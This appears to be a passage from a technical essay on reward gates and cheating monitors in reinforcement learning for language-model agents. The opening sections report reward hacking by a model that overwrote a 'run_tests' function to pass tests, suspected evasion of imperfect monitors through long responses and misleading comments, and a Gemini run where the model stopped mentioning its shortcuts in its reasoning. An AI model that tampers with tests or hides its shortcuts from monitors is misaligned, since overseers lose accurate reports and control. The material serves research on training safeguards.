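A monitor that looks for cheating can make mistakes even before the agent adapts to it. One group of researchers studied this with a deliberate loophole that let them count shortcuts exactly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode programming problems. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called "run_tests" would check its solution, but not that defining its own function with that name would replace the real one.

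Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its responses. With no countermeasure, the model discovered it within about 80 to 100 steps in every training run, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

The researchers compared two ways of handling flagged responses, penalties and screening, with three training runs for each setting. A penalty subtracts as much as a correct answer earns, so a flagged response that passes the tests gains nothing from passing, as under a gate. Screening discards the flagged response, so it affects neither the group's average nor the update.

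With a perfect monitor, the trained models cheated about 0% of the time with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Some cheating remained with screening even though no cheating response contributed to an update. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function did contribute, because the monitor didn't flag them, and replacing the function became more common.

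Imperfect monitors widened the gap between the penalty and screening. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught around 85% to 95% of the cheating. Using this judge with the penalty still gave some protection, but with screening, two of the three runs learned to cheat. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with the penalty. However, the penalty method also penalized innocent responses, and at the same monitor accuracy the models solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than with screening.

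Some models may have learned to exploit the monitors. In runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, while in the other runs it changed little or improved. In one run, the responses became unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. In another, with a monitor that read the model's activations, later responses contained more unnecessary comments and misleading explanations of the code. The runs were too few to establish that these changes were evasion.

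The one failure with the penalty has a simpler explanation. A correct answer earned 3 points and a valid format 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating response earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong response earns 0.5, so on problems the model can't solve, cheating earns more on average than honest failure even if the monitor catches it nine times out of ten. A gate that only withholds the answer reward can't fix this, because a response caught cheating still earns at least as much as an honest failure. For cheating to earn less on average, the penalty must be larger than the answer reward divided by the detection rate, or about 3.33 points here. Xiaomi's rule of reducing a confirmed cheat's reward to 0 has the same limitation if an honest failure also earns 0.

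Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the same point about safety rules in general. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. More training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. This is an argument from incentives, but monitor accuracy did fall in the runs where the agent learned to cheat, as we would expect if the argument is right.

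The required penalty also depends on the monitor's detection rate, which can fall during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small. Setting it very high from the start would allow for a larger drop in detection, but would also penalize responses the monitor flags by mistake more heavily.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google accidentally produced a different kind of displacement. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

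During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

The penalty seems to have changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts far more than how often it took them. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, combining these percentages gives 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

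In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than normal training, caused the silence about hacking. The quoted passage doesn't include how often the model took shortcuts in that run, so it doesn't show whether hiding the reasoning also reduces them.

A gate that requires a useful search changes what information the agent has, because the agent must run the search to get the results. Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning may not stop the model from taking it, since the model can simply leave out the mention. The penalty can also make shortcuts harder to detect, because people were using those mentions to find them.

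Still, in both cases training reinforces the easiest change that satisfies the check, whether that means sending a pointless query or leaving out an admission. Gates that read the reasoning are especially vulnerable. Shu and colleagues' judge, for example, rewards answers that follow from the reasoning, so a model could satisfy it by writing a better justification for an answer it had already chosen. A grader that looks for cheating might catch an agent that admits to copying a repair more easily than one that says nothing, which would train the agent to omit the admission.

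Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes this direct incentive, but a gate on actions still affects the reasoning that came before them, because GRPO reinforces whole rollouts. Baum argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly.

### Telling removal from displacement

A designer can use a check that played no part in training to measure how often the agent takes shortcuts. The LeetCode researchers could do this because they had the real tests as well as the monitor. They also changed the test function's name in the evaluation, so that a model that had only memorised "run_tests" would not count as a general cheat. For search agents, the independent check might be a human audit, as in Cheng and colleagues' work, or a second monitor left out of the reward. If the gate pass rate rises but the shortcut rate measured by the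 independent check stays the same, the shortcut has probably moved.

The shortcut rate should cover all rollouts, not just those that pass the gate. In Google's run, the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention could also have risen because it took fewer of the ones it did mention, so only the total shows whether it took more or fewer shortcuts.

The designer can also change or remove the retrieved evidence and have the agent answer again. Replacing a fact shows whether the answer follows the text, but an agent that checks a false passage against another source and keeps the right answer would wrongly appear to have ignored the evidence. Deleting the passages avoids this, but the agent's reasoning may already contain the fact it needs. Cheng and colleagues left the reasoning in place when they deleted passages, but in follow-up checks, including one that also removed the reasoning, 93%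 to 96% of the results matched the originals. The designer should report separately how many correct answers came without any relevant evidence, since these have no relevant evidence to replace or delete.

The last test is to remove the gate and continue training on the answer reward alone. If the agent keeps searching and stays accurate, the searches were probably helping it. If it soon stops searching and its accuracy doesn't change, the gate was only making it run searches it didn't need. AgentGL comes closest to this test, since its agent kept searching after its search bonus ended. The test has to measure accuracy as well as the number of searches, because an agent can keep making useless searches for some time.

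These tests need tasks where the step is useful and tasks where it isn't. Yang and colleagues reported the effects of their penalty on unnecessary calls only for maths problems, where searching doesn't help. The tasks should also look different from the training tasks. Baum warns that if an agent can recognise the setting where it learned to follow rules, it may learn to follow them only there.

A single training run can be misleading on any of these measures. In most runs of the LeetCode experiment, the model either almost never cheated or ended up cheating about 40% to 60% of the time. Both outcomes sometimes occurred with the same monitor and countermeasure.

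## Whether gates leave too little reward to learn from

If an agent can't pass a check without doing the work, it will rarely pass early in training. A gate strict enough to remove a shortcut may therefore leave too few rewarded rollouts to learn from.

### How often a whole group earns nothing

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its answers right, but only 5% of its rollouts meet a structure gate's condition. If the rollouts that pass are right as often as the others, 1% of rollouts earn the answer reward. The chance that a group of *n* rollouts earns nothing at all is

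(1 − s)^n

where *s* is the share of rollouts that earn the reward. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Gate pass rate | Rollouts that earn the reward | Groups that earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 43% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% |

If no rollout in a group earns a reward, the group's mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. GRPO then gives a rollout that nearly succeeded the same advantage as one full of gibberish. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. With a gate pass rate of 5%, bringing the share of groups with no reward back down to 17% would take about 178 rollouts per question.

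The comparison makes the ungated reward look better than it is, because some of its successes may be lucky guesses, and a group that reinforces guessing is no better than one that provides no learning signal. The formula also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts at half the questions and never succeeds on the rest, its average is still 20%, but 51% of the groups earn no reward.

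Real training sets look more like this uneven case. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters earned no reward on a maths problem. Before training, they earned none on 42% to 46% of the problems in MATH, a standard set, and on 79% to 83% in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass through the data with GRPO lowered these figures only to about 40% and 78%. A structure gate would cause further failures.

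A run with empty groups can still be working. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of its steps had zero reward, but the model was learning steadily from the rest. Empty groups mainly waste computing time. If training also penalises drift from a reference model, however, that penalty is the only training signal in an empty group, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can make the model unlearn what it knows about hard problems.

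### Step scores for groups in which every attempt fails

Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, which would otherwise leave GRPO nothing to learn from. The scores come from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge individual reasoning steps. If a group has both right and wrong answers, they use ordinary GRPO. An outcome gate, by contrast, gives process rewards only when the answer is right.

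Each step gets credit for itself and everything after it:

c(j) = r(j) + r(j + 1) + … + r(last)

where r(j) is the score for step *j*. The method then subtracts the mean of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation, so each step has its own advantage.

Adding the scores of later steps to each step's own score is meant to reward steps that lead to good ones, but it also favours early steps because more steps follow them. Suppose one solution has three steps that each score 0.9, and another has three that each score 0.3. The sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the first solution and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the second, with a mean of 1.2. The last step of the good solution and the first step of the bad one both get 0.9, which is below the mean, so training would discourage them equally.

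The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One combined step score per solution, always used | 10.0% |
| One combined step score per solution, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Separate step credit, always used | 21.7% |
| Separate step credit, only when all answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

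The gate matters more than how the method assigns credit to steps. Both kinds of step score did worse than the answer reward alone when used without the gate, but better when used with it.

The gains are modest. The paper reports improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative changes. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the larger model's 12% comes from AIME, where it solved three problems out of 30 instead of two. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model and beat VeriGate on MATH-500, a test set drawn from MATH.

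It is also unclear how much the step scores help on the problems they are meant for. Agrawal and colleagues report that the share of problems with zero reward fell faster with their method. But on a set of problems that the model still failed after one pass of GRPO, the answer reward stayed close to zero with VeriGate too. The process reward model is also less reliable on harder problems, where it gives many correct solutions low scores. The rule may be even less useful in search, since *Beyond Outcome Rewards* found that credit for evidence helped mainly on questions where the answer scores already differed.

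### Giving different failures different rewards

A designer can also split the gate into several checks and give some credit for each. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that need several tool calls, such as finding the weather at the destination of the user's next flight. The agent has to look up the flight, extract the destination and pass it to a weather tool.

Their reward adds up to 10 points before they rescale it to 1. The agent gets 1 point if a program can parse its calls, up to 3 if the calls match the tools' descriptions, 1 if they all run and 5 if the final answer is right. The first check is a hard gate, because calls that a program can't parse earn nothing. An invalid tool name also removes all 3 points for matching the descriptions. The rewards for different failures are:

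| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| A program can't parse the calls | 0 |
| A call uses a tool that doesn't exist | 0.1 |
| One parameter is wrong and the call fails | About 0.38 |
| All calls match the descriptions, but one fails | 0.4 |
| All calls run, but the answer is wrong | 0.5 |
| All calls run and the answer is right | 1 |

Wrong answers in the same group can now receive different rewards, and training can move the agent from one kind of failure to a less serious one.

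Kulkarni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of this reward and tested it on their own benchmark, whose tools the model hadn't seen in training. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of dependent calls a task needs.

| Reward | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Format, answer and running without errors | 87.3 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
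| Format, answer and matching the descriptions | 95.2 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

The first row matches the arithmetic. Before training, the model solved none of the tasks that needed two or more calls, so nearly all groups for those tasks would have had no correct answers.

When the agent earned partial credit for running without errors but not for matching the descriptions, it learned to send most questions to a few "safe" tools that always ran. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that if they gave the answer less weight, the agent settled for valid calls with wrong answers. A wrong answer still earns up to half the full reward in their design, so the design relies on the large answer weight, rather than an outcome gate, to discourage wrong answers.

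The gains were much smaller on BFCL. The untrained model scored 64.3%, the model trained on format and answers 66.3%, and the model trained with the full reward 68.9%.

Adding worked examples to the training prompts might have been an easier way to start, because it could have given most groups some reward without changing the reward function. With three examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved between 50% and 72% of the tasks that needed several calls. At a 50% success rate, fewer than one group in 200 would earn no reward.

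### Warm starts, easier tasks and lower thresholds

Partial credit helps only if the agent can earn it before it succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through a network with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never succeeded by chance. Two methods that score intermediate steps failed completely, because they judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often, and no attempt succeeded. TIER's checks avoid this problem because a program can check a tool call whether or not the task succeeds.

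Mixing in an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five nodes, did work. A model trained only on the easier networks solved about 65% of the hard ones, and one trained on the mixture solved about 85%. But the easy tasks had to require the same skill. When the easy networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and give up, and when the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. For a search agent, this suggests adding questions that need one or two searches, but not questions it can answer from memory.

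A supervised warm start, in which the model first imitates worked examples, raises the gate pass rate directly. Yan and colleagues relied on one to teach their summary format. A warm start can also limit what the model learns later. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model imitate short maths solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both warm-started models began more accurate than the original model but reached a lower peak, and the longer warm start did more harm. Both models also checked their work and tried alternatives less often. Because the examples were short solutions, this result is a reason to keep a warm start brief and choose examples that contain the behaviour the designer wants, not to avoid warm starts altogether.

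Lowering the gate's threshold takes fewer resources. Sun and colleagues' coding agent learned more quickly to submit changes when any submission opened the gate than when only fixing the bug did. In the earlier calculation, replacing a check that 5% of rollouts pass with one that 50% pass cuts the share of empty groups from 92% to 43%. A looser check is usually easier to fake, so a designer may want to tighten it as the agent improves.

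The last option is to discard empty groups and sample more, as DAPO does. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A²TGPO* that this effectively tripled the number of rollouts per training step in their search experiments. When 92% of groups are empty, finding a useful one would take about 13 groups on average. Resampling therefore makes sense for a gate that agents often pass, but takes a great deal of compute when they rarely pass it.

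### Penalties for failing the check

Some designers give a negative reward for failing the check, so that a rollout that fails it scores lower than one that passes but answers wrongly. If the reward is −1 for failing the check, 0 for passing with a wrong answer and 1 for passing with a right one, a group provides no learning signal only when all its rollouts get the same reward. At a gate pass rate of 5%, this reduces the share of groups without a signal from 92% to 66%. But most of the groups that gain a signal contain no right answers, so they only teach the agent to pass the check.

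Under GRPO, a penalty for failing a check is equivalent to a bonus for passing it, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. In the four-rollout example, a penalty of 0.5 for not searching gives the same advantages as the structure gate with an ungated half point for searching. Raising the penalty to 1 gives the failed search an advantage of +0.30, so training would reinforce it.

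Zeng and colleagues compared two rewards for training models on maths problems. One depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the other also gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy still fell later in training. They conclude that rigid format rules penalise correct attempts and discourage exploration.

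Later experiments with large format rewards mostly agree. In *MEM1*, a penalty of −1 for wrong markers made the agent learn faster, but its exact-match score ended at 0.466, compared with 0.709 when it was rewarded only for answers. *FrameThinker* (2025), which trains a model to examine long videos in several steps, gave a format reward about as large as the answer reward. The model stopped examining the video and guessed, because each action risked a format error, while guessing safely earned the format reward.

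Other results are neutral or positive. In *STVG-R1* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in videos, removing the format reward made almost no difference because the model already used the required markers. In *SSRL* (2025), where a model answers its own search queries from memory, a format reward improved results on every benchmark and stopped responses from growing very long. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) has no separate format reward but uses a hard gate, counting only answers between the right markers. Before training, the model often used those markers when prompted, and it quickly learned to use them more consistently.

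The initial pass rate explains much of this pattern, although not the late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B. The other important factor is where the reward ranks a right answer that fails the check. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, use a softer rule for search agents that keeps every right answer above every wrong one:

| Rollout | Hard gate | Penalty of 1 | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
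| Right answer, invalid format | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 0 | −1 | 0 or 0.1 |

The 0.1 is for a response that at least marks its answer. This ranking suits a format check, because a right answer with a missing marker is still mostly what the designer wants. It would not suit a check that the agent searched, because a lucky guess would earn 0.8, far more than a failed search, and training would keep reinforcing guesses. A gate has to rank some right answers low to discourage guessing, so the designer has to be confident that the agent shouldn't learn from the answers the gate rejects.

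### Whether a gate has to be smooth

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO don't need a differentiable reward. As the update formula from *BOW* shows, they differentiate only the model's probabilities and multiply the result by the reward. The average reward also changes smoothly as the model changes, because the probabilities do, even if the reward for a single rollout jumps. Verma argues that a gate should open smoothly as the answer improves, partly because this keeps the reward differentiable, while a jump from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable. But Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 using only an exact-match reward, which jumps from 0 to 1.

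Verma's gate depends on F1, which takes only a few values for a short answer because it counts whole words. The gate's input therefore isn't smooth, and a table with the same outputs for those values would train the agent in exactly the same way.

Verma also notes that a smooth gate can help by ranking near misses. Suppose two rollouts both answer "McComb" instead of "McComb, Mississippi", and only one found the answer in a retrieved passage, which earns a process reward of 0.5. A gate that opens only for an exact match gives neither rollout the process reward. Verma's gate gives the supported answer an extra 0.22, so training reinforces it more. A hard gate that opened at an F1 of 0.5 would give it the full 0.5. A lower threshold can therefore separate near misses as well as a smooth curve can.

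Verma's smooth gate doesn't help when every answer is completely wrong, because it is then fully closed. Verma acknowledges this and suggests leaving some terms outside the gate, such as rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for repeating an action, so that failed rollouts still receive different rewards.

The evidence on graded scores is mixed. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) trains models to follow instructions with several constraints, and found that replacing a judge's probabilities with 0 or 1 made the results worse. Shu and colleagues found the opposite when they scored reasoning. A finer score helps if the differences between rollouts are real, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also enlarges a judge's random errors. If a group of failed rollouts differs only by such errors, a hard gate that gives the group no learning signal is better than training on noise.

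### When the check rejects valid work

Gates can also leave too little reward because their checks are wrong. Verma gives the example of a program that compares answers as text and marks 0.5 wrong because the reference answer is 1/2. In one of Verma's evaluations, a model hit its 512-token limit before giving a final answer, and the program scored a number from its working instead. With a longer limit and a stricter rule for finding the answer, the same model scored 90.5%.

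Such errors can make learning a format look like learning to reason. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored models on MATH-500 with a strict check that required the right format and a lenient one that didn't. Training on simpler maths problems raised strict accuracy by 13 percentage points but lenient accuracy by only 3, so most of the apparent improvement was in formatting answers correctly.

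Wrongful rejections accumulate when a rollout must pass several checks. If each of four checks wrongly rejects 10% of valid rollouts, independently of the others, 66% of valid rollouts pass all four. An agent that produces valid rollouts 20% of the time then earns the reward 13% of the time, and the share of eight-rollout groups in which no rollout earns the reward rises from 17% to 32%.

Wrong rejections reduce the amount of reward and also discourage valid work. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight are equally good, but the gate accepts only one of them, and the other six get no reward. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the wrongly rejected one gets −0.38. Random rejections mostly weaken the signal, but if the check always rejects the same kind of valid work, the agent learns to avoid it.

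Kulkarni and colleagues think this happened when they trained their model with ToolRL's reward, which compares the agent's calls with a reference solution. Tasks with many calls often have several valid solutions, and an agent that uses one other than the reference loses reward. The trained model solved 24% of tasks with four calls and none with five or six. TIER accepts any sequence of calls that runs and gives the right answer. The two rewards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference solution.

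Discarding rollouts can likewise leave too little data to learn from. Verma followed common advice to treat any response that reached the length limit as incomplete and ignore it. Many of the agent's good responses were long, so this removed most of the data and left too few rollouts in each group to compare. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

A designer can look for these errors by reading a sample of the rollouts that gave the right answer but failed the gate. If most are guesses, the gate is correctly withholding the reward, and the designer can raise a low pass rate with easier questions or a warm start. If many are sound, the designer should fix the check first, because training would otherwise raise the pass rate partly by teaching the agent to avoid valid solutions.
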